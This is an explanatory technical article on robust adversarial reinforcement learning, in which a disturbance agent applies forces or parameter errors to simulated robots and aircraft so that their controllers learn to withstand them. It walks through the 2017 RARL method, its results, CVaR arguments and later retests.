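# Adversarial disturbance agents in robust adversarial reinforcement learning

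## Background: policies, disturbances and the scarcity of failures

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a robot controller, or any other program that acts step by step, against a second program that learns to make it fail. The program being trained is called the protagonist, and its opponent is called the adversary, or adversarial disturbance agent. The adversary pushes the protagonist, perturbs its sensor readings or plays against it, so that the protagonist learns to keep working in bad conditions. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The idea of treating disturbances as an opponent's moves is older and comes from control engineering, where designers apply it to wind, friction and errors in their own models.

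### A robot that must keep walking

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes how controllers were trained in simulation, on a single graphics card, to keep a humanoid robot walking while something pushes it. This set-up is useful for introducing vocabulary.

The state is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including joint angles, velocities and the tilt of the torso. The action is what the controller sends to the motors, here a target position for each joint. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number that scores the step. Seo and colleagues reward the robot for matching a commanded walking speed and for every step without a fall, and subtract points for a leaning torso, crossed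 feet and jerky movement. An episode is one run of the task, which here lasts at most 20 seconds and ends early if any part of the robot other than the feet touches the ground. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted (in the walking task, each step counts 0.97 times as much as the step before). Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

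A disturbance is any input to the system that the protagonist does not choose. Simulators typically model a push as a sudden change in the velocity of the robot's body. Seo and colleagues apply one every 5 to 10 seconds in their ordinary tasks and every 1 to 3 seconds in the hard version. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives typical ranges for a humanoid: pushes that change the forward velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction, static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, and a torso up to 1 kilogram lighter or 2 kilograms heavier than nominal. Domain randomization draws such parameters and disturbances at random, without an adversary. It is standard practice for walking robots, and an adversary has to improve on it to be useful.

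### Why failures are scarce

Suppose training has gone well and the robot now falls in one episode out of 100,000. The chance of seeing no falls in the next 100,000 episodes is $(1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, we need about 300,000 episodes, which is nearly 1,700 hours of walking at 20 seconds per episode. Gathering a thousand falls would take about 100 million episodes, or 63 years. A simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel cuts this to days, but the policy changes with every training update, so the conditions that made last week's policy fall may not make the current one fall.

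Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, for just under 300,000 episodes each. The median agent then fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who drew starting positions at random would have needed more episodes to be fairly sure of seeing a fall than the agent had needed to learn the task. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, but 36 never fell during random testing and so could not be ranked against each other. In general, they say, a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. For example, a carmaker that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles must drive at least 100 million test miles.

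The scarcity of failures makes learning difficult as well as testing. A policy improves because some actions in its data turned out better than others. If almost all of the data show steady walking, they contain almost no information about where to put a foot when the body is already toppling, which is when foot placement matters most.

The scarcity of failures is a bigger problem for a safety critic, a learned function that estimates from a state and an action whether failure can still be avoided. A safety filter, the runtime rule that replaces dangerous actions, can then rely on that estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each moment of a simulated walk by whether the robot stays up for a set number of further steps, and the best setting was 25 steps, or half a second. If the robot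 falls once in 100,000 episodes, only about 25 of 100 million steps are unsafe, and a critic that called every step safe would be wrong once in four million steps. A wider definition of danger hardly helps. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) kept the last 150 steps before each fall of a four-legged robot, which would still be only 150 in 100 million.

The problem also grows as training succeeds. Ju and colleagues point out that as falls become rare, the critic's data shift towards safe samples, and the critic can forget kinds of failure it once recognized. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related gap. A critic trained only on a cautious policy's data has few examples of where other actions lead, but in use it has to evaluate the bolder actions of a policy trying to complete a task.

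### A game between two agents

An adversary makes failures common by choosing the disturbances. The formal setting is a zero-sum Markov game, a sequential game in which two agents act on one environment and one agent's reward is the negative of the other's. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives a current formulation. At each step, both agents observe the state $s_t$, then simultaneously choose an action $a_t$ (the protagonist) and a disturbance $w_t$ (the adversary). The next state depends on $s_t$, $a_t$ and $w_t$. The protagonist then receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t, w_t)$ and the adversary $-r(s_t, a_t, w_t)$.

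With $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right].$$

For any given protagonist, the inner minimum selects the adversary's best response, which is the adversary that leaves the protagonist with the lowest expected return. The outer maximum then selects the protagonist for which this lowest return is highest. If one walking policy earns 100 points undisturbed and 20 under its worst pushes, and another earns 85 and 60, the first scores higher in ordinary training but the second scores higher under the minimax objective.

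All of this assumes a disturbance budget, which limits what the adversary may do. An adversary with unlimited force could knock over any robot, leaving the policy nothing to learn. The game reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the adversary can apply no force.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) brought the two-agent scheme to deep networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that practice against pushes should help a robot on an unfamiliar floor because an error in the model is equivalent to an extra force. A floor with more friction than the simulated one acts on the robot like forces at the feet, directed against its motion. A policy that withstands every force within some budget therefore also withstands every modelling error that amounts to such a force.

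### Nature as an opponent

That equivalence comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory concerned with worst-case design. *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) gives the aim as acceptable performance for a whole family of systems under various disturbances, whereas classical design assumes one known system and known inputs. For example, an engineer using this approach treats the wind as an adversary trying to cause the most trouble, rather than as random.

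Let $z_k$ be the error that the controller should keep small at step $k$, and $w_k$ the disturbance. For a system that starts at rest, the gain condition is

$$\sum_{k} \lVert z_k \rVert^2 \ \le\ \gamma^2 \sum_{k} \lVert w_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{for every disturbance } w.$$

The accumulated squared error is at most $\gamma^2$ times the accumulated squared disturbance. Here $\gamma$ is a bound on the gain, and a smaller $\gamma$ means a more robust system. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the squared disturbances add up to 1, the squared errors add up to at most 4, no matter when the disturbances occur.

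The words "for every disturbance" are important, as a simple example shows. Suppose a robot's lean halves at each step and the current push is then added to it, so that $x_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_k + w_k$. If the pushes are independent random draws with mean zero, the accumulated squared lean is about 1.33 times the accumulated squared push. If the push is constant for a long time, the lean settles at twice the push and the ratio approaches 4. The smallest valid $\gamma$ is therefore 2, and a test that used only random pushes would underestimate the worst-case ratio by a factor of three.

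Moving everything to one side turns the condition into a game. As *Time-domain game interpretation of optimal control* sets out, the controller tries to minimize, and the disturbance to maximize, the score

$$J = \sum_{k} \left( \lVert z_k \rVert^2 - \gamma^2 \lVert w_k \rVert^2 \right),$$

and the gain condition holds if no disturbance can make $J$ positive. The second term works as a price. A larger push pays for the opponent only if the damage grows by more than $\gamma^2$ times the extra squared force. Control theorists did not begin with this picture. According to *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, they first posed the problem in terms of frequencies, found it hard to solve in that form, and moved to step-by-step solutions in time, which Başar then recast as a zero-sum game between control and disturbance.

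For linear systems, solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives the game's exact solution. Robots are nonlinear, and Lee and Lee describe nonlinear games as intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. Reinforcement learning can instead approximate a solution by trial and error.

### An actor, a disturber and a critic

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, took that step in a conference paper of 2000, followed by a journal version in 2005. They extended the actor-critic design, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict the return, by adding a third part, the disturber. The actor outputs a control input $u$, the disturber outputs a disturbance $w$, and the critic estimates the value of the game under the augmented reward

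$$q = r(x, u) + \gamma^2 w^2 .$$

The extra term is the disturbance penalty from the H-infinity game with its sign reversed, because the actor maximizes a reward, whereas the controller minimized a cost. Each push adds a penalty to the total that the disturber is trying to lower, so the disturber gains only from pushes that reduce the actor's reward by more than the penalty adds.

Learning uses a single signal, the difference between what the critic predicted and what happened. The actor and the disturber each add a little random variation to their outputs. When the result is better than predicted, the actor shifts towards its variation and the disturber shifts away from its own. When the result is worse, both shifts reverse.

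Morimoto and Doya tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Near the upright position the pendulum is almost linear, so they could check the learned values against the exact Riccati solution. The critic converged to it, and the actor and disturber came very close. For the full task of swinging the pendulum up from below, they derived the control and the worst disturbance from the slope of the learned value function, without separate networks for the two. Both this robust controller and a standard one learned to swing up a pendulum of 1 kilogram with a friction coefficient of 0.01, though the standard one needed fewer swings. On a pendulum of 3 kilograms with friction of 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one failed.

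The pendulum's equation of motion shows why a disturber that only applies torque can prepare a controller for a heavier weight. Tripling the mass leaves the acceleration due to gravity unchanged but cuts the effect of the motor to a third. For a controller trained on the light pendulum, this is the same as an opponent cancelling two thirds of every torque the controller applies, which random noise would almost never do. Morimoto and Doya note more generally that modelling errors can produce strongly correlated disturbances, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. However, one altered pendulum in simulation is weak evidence for the method.

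### Waiting, randomizing, or training an adversary

A developer can collect hard cases by waiting for failures in use. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours for the earlier controller of Spot, the company's four-legged robot. This is the same order of magnitude as one fall per 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds, or about 560 hours. At that rate, the company's test fleet, which walks more than 2,000 hours a week, would record three or four falls a week. Engineers recreate the falls in simulation, when the simulated physics allows it, and add them to the training or test set. Failures collected this way are known to happen in use, but they are few and expensive, and they become available only after the controller is running on real robots.

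Positions that once led to failure can also stop doing so. Uesato and colleagues restarted their humanoids from every position that had led to a fall during training. This usually found a new fall much sooner than random testing did, taking about 10,000 episodes in the median case. For one agent out of five, however, none of the old positions led to a fall any longer, although the agent still fell from others.

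Domain randomization takes little computation and needs no record of past accidents. However, the designer has to guess the ranges, and rare combinations stay rare within them. Suppose a robot falls only after three pushes in a row that all come from the same particular tenth of possible directions and the strongest tenth of magnitudes. With ten random pushes per episode, this happens about once in 125,000 episodes, so randomized training would hardly ever expose the weakness.

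A trained adversary could deliver those three pushes in every episode. Even an adversary with little freedom can find failures in far fewer episodes than random testing. The one built by Uesato and colleagues chose only the humanoid's starting position, from the same positions that random testing could draw, using a failure predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. In the median case, it found a fall after 33 episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, against 77 hours for random testing.

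Using an adversary to find failures means losing direct evidence of how often they would occur without it. A fall that the adversary causes in every episode may also be likely under the disturbances of ordinary use, or it may reflect a shared weakness that other adversaries and conditions also expose. It may equally be specific to one policy, simulator or adversary.

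## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: the 2017 algorithm and its results

Pinto and colleagues named their two-agent scheme robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and tested it on five simulated bodies. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, and two groups re-ran it in the autumn of 2026.

### Two agents trained in turn

Solving the game exactly means finding an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. Pinto and colleagues rule this out for their tasks because the computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the size of the action spaces. Instead, they alternate between training the protagonist and training the adversary. While the protagonist trains, the adversary's policy is fixed, so its pushes are part of the environment and any standard algorithm can be used. The adversary is trained the same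 way, with the walking robot and its fixed policy as part of the environment.

```
start with random policies: μ (protagonist) and ν (adversary)
repeat N_iter times:
    repeat N_μ times:                  # ν stays frozen
        run N_traj episodes with μ and ν both acting
        keep the states, μ's actions and the rewards r
        update μ to raise its return
    repeat N_ν times:                  # μ stays frozen
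        run N_traj new episodes with μ and ν both acting
        keep the states, ν's actions and the rewards −r
        update ν to raise its return
return μ and ν
```

Before updating each agent, the algorithm discards the other agent's actions. The adversary's pushes therefore affect the protagonist's update only by changing how the body moves, and neither agent needs a model of the other.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist facing one fixed adversary could overfit to its disturbances. Alternating training also has problems, including instability, which a later section covers.

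The update step uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO uses a batch of episodes to compute a policy change that should raise the return, and it limits how far the action probabilities may move from their old values. Each agent has a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For the largest bodies in the study, each network has fewer than 6,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. Pinto and colleagues do not report the force limits or the number of updates each agent made per turn. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the algorithm in *RobustRLlib*, with a force limit of 5 newtons for the three running and hopping bodies and equal turns for both agents.

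The tasks are standard ones from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

| Task | Body | Protagonist controls | Adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole hinged on a cart | Force on the cart | Centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | Six joints | Torso and both feet |
| Swimmer | Three-link chain in a thick fluid | Two joints | Centre of the body |
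| Hopper | One-legged jumper | Three joints | Foot |
| Walker2d | Two-legged walker | Six joints | Both feet |

Pinto and colleagues chose these points by hand, using their knowledge of where each body is weak. This makes the adversary's search easier but limits the failures it can find. For example, the hopper's adversary cannot push the torso.

### Results without disturbance

Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the random starting point. Pinto and colleagues report that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. They therefore trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with a baseline, TRPO without an adversary. The RARL policies had a higher average reward than the baseline policies on all four of the harder tasks, even when tested without disturbances. On the hopper, RARL's results also varied much less from run to run.

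They also report the best policy that each method produced, with the standard deviation of its return:

| Task | Baseline | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +351 (6.9%) |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −4 (1.1%) |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −24 (0.7%) |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +436 (8.0%) |

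RARL's best policy clearly outperforms the baseline's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but does slightly worse on the swimmer and the hopper. The pendulum task is too easy to distinguish the methods. The hopper loss is tiny, but it is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations, so it is at least as consistent as the gain on Walker2d. RARL's returns also vary more from episode to episode on three of the five tasks. RARL's best policy beats the baseline's on only two of the five tasks, although the paper's abstract claims that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary present.

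However, the best of 50 runs is a poor guide to what a developer who trains once should expect. Pinto and colleagues also sorted each set of 50 policies by return, compared the sets rank by rank, and found marked gains on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. On Swimmer and Hopper, training with an adversary seems to have made bad runs rarer without improving the best ones. This is plausibly because the adversary's pushes carry the protagonist into states it would otherwise seldom visit, but no experiment in the paper isolates the cause.

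### Fresh adversaries, changed masses and changed floors

To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. This approximates the policy's exploitability, which is how much it loses to a best response, but tends to underestimate it because the new adversary may miss the most damaging pushes. The RARL policies kept more of their return than the baseline policies did, which Pinto and colleagues attributed to training against similar adversaries. The result therefore shows that RARL made policies more robust to the kind of adversary they trained against, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of disturbance.

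The tests with altered physics are more informative, because no adversary chose the conditions. Pinto and colleagues trained each policy at one mass and one friction coefficient, then tested it at others. They varied the mass of the pole for the pendulum and the mass of the torso for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They also varied friction for those three, and varied mass and friction together for two of them. They left out the swimmer, which such changes hardly affect. The baseline's returns fell sharply as friction moved away from its training value, while RARL's fell less. When both mass and friction changed, RARL had higher returns in most combinations.

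The adversary only applied forces and never changed a mass or a floor. Training against it still helped with heavier bodies and different floors, which suggests that the forces exposed weaknesses that also matter under those changes. This is the expected result if a modelling error acts like an extra force. More recent evidence is mixed. Lee and Lee trained a controller only against forces and then changed the masses. On a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared in eight of nine combinations of masses, but its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum.

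The baseline in the 2017 experiments was trained without any disturbance. Pinto and colleagues did not test policies trained under random pushes of the same size, which would have shown whether the adversary's choice of pushes mattered. They also did not compare their method with domain randomization over mass and friction, which would have been an even stronger competitor. They ran nothing on hardware, although the difficulty of moving policies from simulation to real robots was one of their main reasons for developing the method. Changing a simulated mass is at best a stand-in for that step, since the altered simulator keeps all the other simplifications of the original.

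### What the adversaries learned

Pinto and colleagues plotted the adversary's forces on two tasks to see whether people could interpret them. In the pendulum task, when the cart is still and the pole is leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart must then speed up to stay under the pole, which can carry it off the end of its track. A push in the opposite direction would do less harm, because the cart could catch the pole by slowing down.

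While the hopper's foot is in the air, the adversary pushes it horizontally to hold back the motion. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes it upward, which takes weight off the foot and reduces its grip.

These strategies follow from the mechanics of a pole on a cart and a foot on a floor, so they would trouble almost any controller for those bodies and don't seem to be specific to one network. Two illustrated examples are limited evidence, though, and a robot might never encounter a force in use even if it makes mechanical sense.

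Pinto and colleagues compare the adversary's role to hard-example mining, a technique from image recognition in which a developer trains a detector, collects the images on which it does worst, and trains it again with extra weight on those images. The RARL adversary similarly concentrates the protagonist's training on episodes that go badly. However, the adversary creates its hard examples instead of selecting them from a fixed collection of real ones, so only the disturbance budget keeps them close to real conditions.

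### Is a stronger adversary the same as a lower percentile?

Pinto and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the method. Suppose the robot may meet many different floors, loads and motors. Ordinary training raises the average return over all of them, which may leave a policy that fails badly on some. A cautious designer could instead maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst cases only. For a return $Z$ with a continuous distribution and a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

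$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha(Z)\,\right],$$

where $q_\alpha(Z)$ is the value that $Z$ stays below with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is the mean of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst outcome that can occur.

Finding the worst 5 per cent by random sampling takes many samples. Pinto and colleagues argue that an adversary samples from the worst percentiles automatically by lowering the protagonist's return. The force available to the adversary replaces $\alpha$. Zero force gives ordinary training, and increasing the force makes RARL optimize for lower and lower percentiles.

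An exact equivalence between CVaR and an adversary does exist, but the adversary in question does not push anything. It can only change the odds. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\,\xi Z\,] \quad \text{with } 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ and } \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor $\xi$ of at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. Suppose a robot earns 100 points in 90 per cent of episodes, 50 points in 8 per cent and nothing in 2 per cent. The worst tenth of its episodes averages 40 points. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can multiply each probability by up to ten, so it raises the probability of earning nothing to 20 per cent and of earning 50 points to 80 per cent, which leaves no chance of earning 100. The mean under the new probabilities is also 40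 points.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to decisions made over many steps. At each step $t$, the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to each possible next state by a factor $\delta_t$. Along every possible trajectory, the factors must satisfy

$$\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \eta .$$

Chow and colleagues proved that the worst expected result under this budget equals the CVaR at $\alpha = 1/\eta$. The budget covers the whole episode, so the adversary cannot force the worst outcome at every step. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives a small example with $\alpha = 0.1$, which lets the adversary increase probabilities along a path by a total factor of ten. The adversary uses the entire budget to raise the probability of one bad transition from 0.1 to 1, so all later transitions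 on that path keep their original probabilities.

An adversary with a limit on its force can still push the robot into states that it would never have reached undisturbed. An adversary that changes only the probabilities of events cannot do this, because it cannot produce an event that had no chance of happening. It would have no probabilities to change in the simulated physics of the 2017 tasks, which is deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same forces always lead to the same next state.

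The force limit also applies separately at each step. An adversary limited to 5 newtons can apply all 5 on the first step and again on each of the next 999, so it never has to save force for when the robot is most vulnerable.

Most importantly, a force has no percentile until someone specifies how often such forces occur. Suppose the adversary pushes a robot to the left at full strength for all 1,000 steps of an episode. If the robot will work in a steady wind that is equally likely to blow left or right, this happens in half of all episodes. An adversary that could double probabilities would make it certain, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. If the direction of each push is instead an independent coin toss, the same sequence of forces, under the same force limit, has a probability of $2^{-1000}$, and making it certain corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-301}$.

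The claim is partly correct. Raising the force limit gives the adversary more options without removing any, so the protagonist's worst-case return cannot rise, just as CVaR cannot rise when $\alpha$ falls. The two scales also agree at zero force. But no fixed rule matches intermediate force limits to values of $\alpha$, and the scales differ at the other extreme. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome that natural chance allows, whereas enough force makes any task impossible.

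Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACReL*, also call RARL's CVaR objective "only an informal one", because no one can link a range of forces to a particular $\alpha$. Their own method trains an adversary on the budget of Chow and colleagues. They tested it on a grid where an agent must walk past lava to a goal and one move in ten is random. The trained adversary made random moves more likely near the lava and less likely in safe areas, which recovered some budget for later. The method's precision depends on access to the simulator's transition probabilities, which a robot simulator does not normally provide.

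A return measured against a RARL adversary is the robot's return under the most damaging forces of a given size that this one adversary found, so it does not estimate how the robot performs in its worst 5 per cent of episodes.

### Two retests from 2026

Chen and colleagues compared 20 learning algorithms under changes that all but a few of them had never met in training. On the running and hopping tasks, for example, they altered gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 40 per cent. They scaled returns so that, on these tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. RARL and domain randomization, grouped together as methods that disturb the training environment, averaged 6.6 points more than the same learning algorithms without disturbances (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6). Because this average combines the two methods, it does not show how much of the gain came from RARL's adversary.

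In a separate set of tests on the hopper, a version of domain randomization performed best of all the methods under changed dynamics. The comparison favoured it because it was built on soft actor-critic (SAC), which generally did better on these bodies than the algorithms underlying RARL. It had also been trained with motor strengths up to 10 per cent above and below normal, and three of the five tests changed motor strength. Even so, a developer who knows roughly which quantities will vary has good reason to try randomizing them before training an adversary.

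In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with fresh adversaries. They built RARL on SAC and used five training runs on each of four tasks.

| Task | RARL, attacked by a fresh adversary | SAC, not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 260.9 ± 55.8 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 119.1 ± 159.8 |
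| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 275.0 ± 62.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RARL policies under attack scored about as well as plain SAC policies did without an adversary. This could mean that RARL resists attack very well, or that the newly trained adversaries were weak. Attacking the SAC policies too would have shown which. Wu and colleagues did not do this, reasoning that SAC has no adversary of its own, but Pinto and colleagues had trained adversaries against policies trained without one in 2017. On Hopper-Stand, scores vary too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful.

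### An aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, compared adversarial disturbances with random ones, which the 2017 paper did not do. They simulated a 4.9-kilogram uncrewed aeroplane with a 2.1-metre wingspan and trained controllers to fly it along figure-of-eight paths. The simulation included sensor noise, a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second, and gusts.

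The adversary disturbed the aircraft indirectly, by adding errors to the six coefficients from which the simulator computes the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to set limits on the size of each error and on how fast it could change. The disturbance budget was therefore based on measurements, unlike a force limit chosen by hand. The controllers in the comparison group trained under random errors with the same limits on size and rate of change.

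Marquis and colleagues trained four policies in each group and flew each policy 1,000 times. The test disturbances came from an adversary trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller, so they were not tailored to any of the tested policies.

| Training | Mean distance from path | Average of each flight's largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 100 iterations | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
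| Random errors, 500 iterations | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary, 100 iterations | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary, 500 iterations | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

The four policies trained against the adversary for 500 iterations performed best, and the benefit was greatest for the largest deviations from the path. Each policy's maximum deviation was smaller than that of any of the eight policies trained on random errors. The four rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, while the other groups occasionally strayed as far as 25. The mean distances differed less, and the best policy trained on random errors (4.37 metres) did slightly better than the worst of these four (4.45 metres).

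After only 100 iterations, the policies trained against the adversary performed worst of all. Marquis and colleagues suspect that these policies had not yet converged and also had to cope with an opponent that was learning. Adversarial training also takes more computation per iteration, because the adversary needs its own practice flights. But the extra computation is unlikely to explain the final advantage, since the policies trained on random errors gained no accuracy between 100 and 500 iterations.

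Another policy, trained for 1,000 iterations against an adversary, averaged 2.29 metres from the path under random errors and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones. The conventional controller averaged 4.98 and 5.96 metres. Although the two controllers have very different designs, the adversarial errors increased the mean distance by about a fifth for both. This suggests a weakness in how the aircraft responds more than a quirk of one policy.

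The adversary kept the coefficients at their limits for much of the flight because nothing in its reward discouraged this. It switched to rapid oscillations as the aircraft came out of a turn into straight flight. The flight data support the size and speed of these errors but not their pattern, so the deviations may still be much larger than any the aircraft would show in ordinary weather. Marquis and colleagues have not yet flown the controller on the real aircraft.

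## What the adversary may change and what it is rewarded for

The adversary in the aircraft study could change only six aerodynamic coefficients, so every failure it found came from errors in those coefficients. Every disturbance agent is similarly limited to finding failures that its inputs can cause, its budget allows and its reward encourages. Longer training does not reveal the others.

### Four kinds of input

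*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies robust methods by what they disturb: observations, actions, dynamics or rewards. For a robot, disturbing the dynamics usually means applying forces or changing physical parameters, so an adversary for a robot typically has one or more of these inputs:

| Input | What the adversary does | Condition it resembles | Typical budget |
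|---|---|---|---|
| External force | Pushes chosen points of the body | A shove, wind | Newtons per step |
| Action | Alters the command before the motors receive it | A worn or miscalibrated motor | A probability or weight α |
| Observation | Alters the readings that the policy receives | A sensor error | A distance ε from the true reading |
| Physical parameter | Changes a mass, length or friction coefficient | A payload, a wet floor | A range, sometimes with a limit on the rate of change |

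Pinto and colleagues point out that an adversary in a simulator can act in ways the protagonist cannot. It can push the protagonist's body at points that have no motor, or change a mass or a friction coefficient during an episode.

An adversary on the action channel has less freedom, since it can only do what the robot's own motors can do. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ replaces the protagonist's policy $\pi$ on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the steps:

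$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

In the noisy version, the robot always executes a weighted sum of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

Suppose motor commands run from −1 to 1, the protagonist chooses 0.5, the adversary chooses −1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the motor receives 0.5 on about nine steps out of ten and −1 on the rest. In the noisy version, it receives 0.35 on every step. The average command is the same in both, but Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden shove and the noisy version to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

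In the probabilistic version, only one agent's command takes effect at each step, so the protagonist gains nothing by being unpredictable, and Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. In the noisy version, the two commands combine, so the protagonist may have to randomize to prevent the adversary from tailoring its command to the protagonist's.

Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated hopper with five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, then tested it at masses not used in training. The probabilistic version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. With settings chosen on the hopper, both versions outperformed ordinary training on most other bodies, even without disturbances. However, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest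 that the settings may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for a balancing task.

Lee and Lee had similar trouble with their own single pendulum at $\alpha = 0.1$. In tests without disturbance, the average cost was 0.61 after ordinary training, 4.24 after training with the probabilistic version and 8.17 after training with the noisy one. The same $\alpha$ can evidently be much more severe for one system than for another.

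An adversary that alters observations leaves the body's true state unchanged. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, write the set of actions it can provoke from a deterministic policy as

$$\Omega(s) = \{\, \pi(\tilde s) : \lVert \tilde s - s \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The adversary can only make the robot do what the policy would have done in some nearby state $\tilde s$. If the policy gives almost the same command for all readings within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the adversary has almost no effect. These failures depend on how one network responds to small changes in its input, so they are more likely to be quirks of that network than are failures caused by a shove, whose effect depends mainly on mechanics.

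### When a force can stand in for a wrong mass

Pinto and colleagues let their adversary apply only forces, arguing that a modelling error is equivalent to an extra force. For example, suppose a simulator gives a body on a frictionless surface a mass of 1 kilogram, its real mass is 1.5 kilograms, and a motor pushes it with 2 newtons. The real body accelerates at $2/1.5 = 1.33$ metres per second squared, but the simulated one accelerates at 2. To make the simulated body move like the real one, the adversary must add a force $w$ such that $(2 + w)/1 = 1.33$, so $w = -0.67$ newtons.

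With $\hat m$ for the modelled mass, $m$ for the real mass and $u$ for the motor's push, the general formula is

$$w = \left(\frac{\hat m}{m} - 1\right) u .$$

Here $w = -u/3$, so the force needed grows with the control input. It is zero when the motor is off and 2 newtons when the motor pushes with 6 newtons. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 newtons can reproduce this mass error only while the motor pushes with 1.5 newtons or less. When the motor pushes with 2 newtons, the heaviest body the adversary can imitate weighs 1.33 kilograms. A policy could withstand every force within that budget and still fail with the real body.

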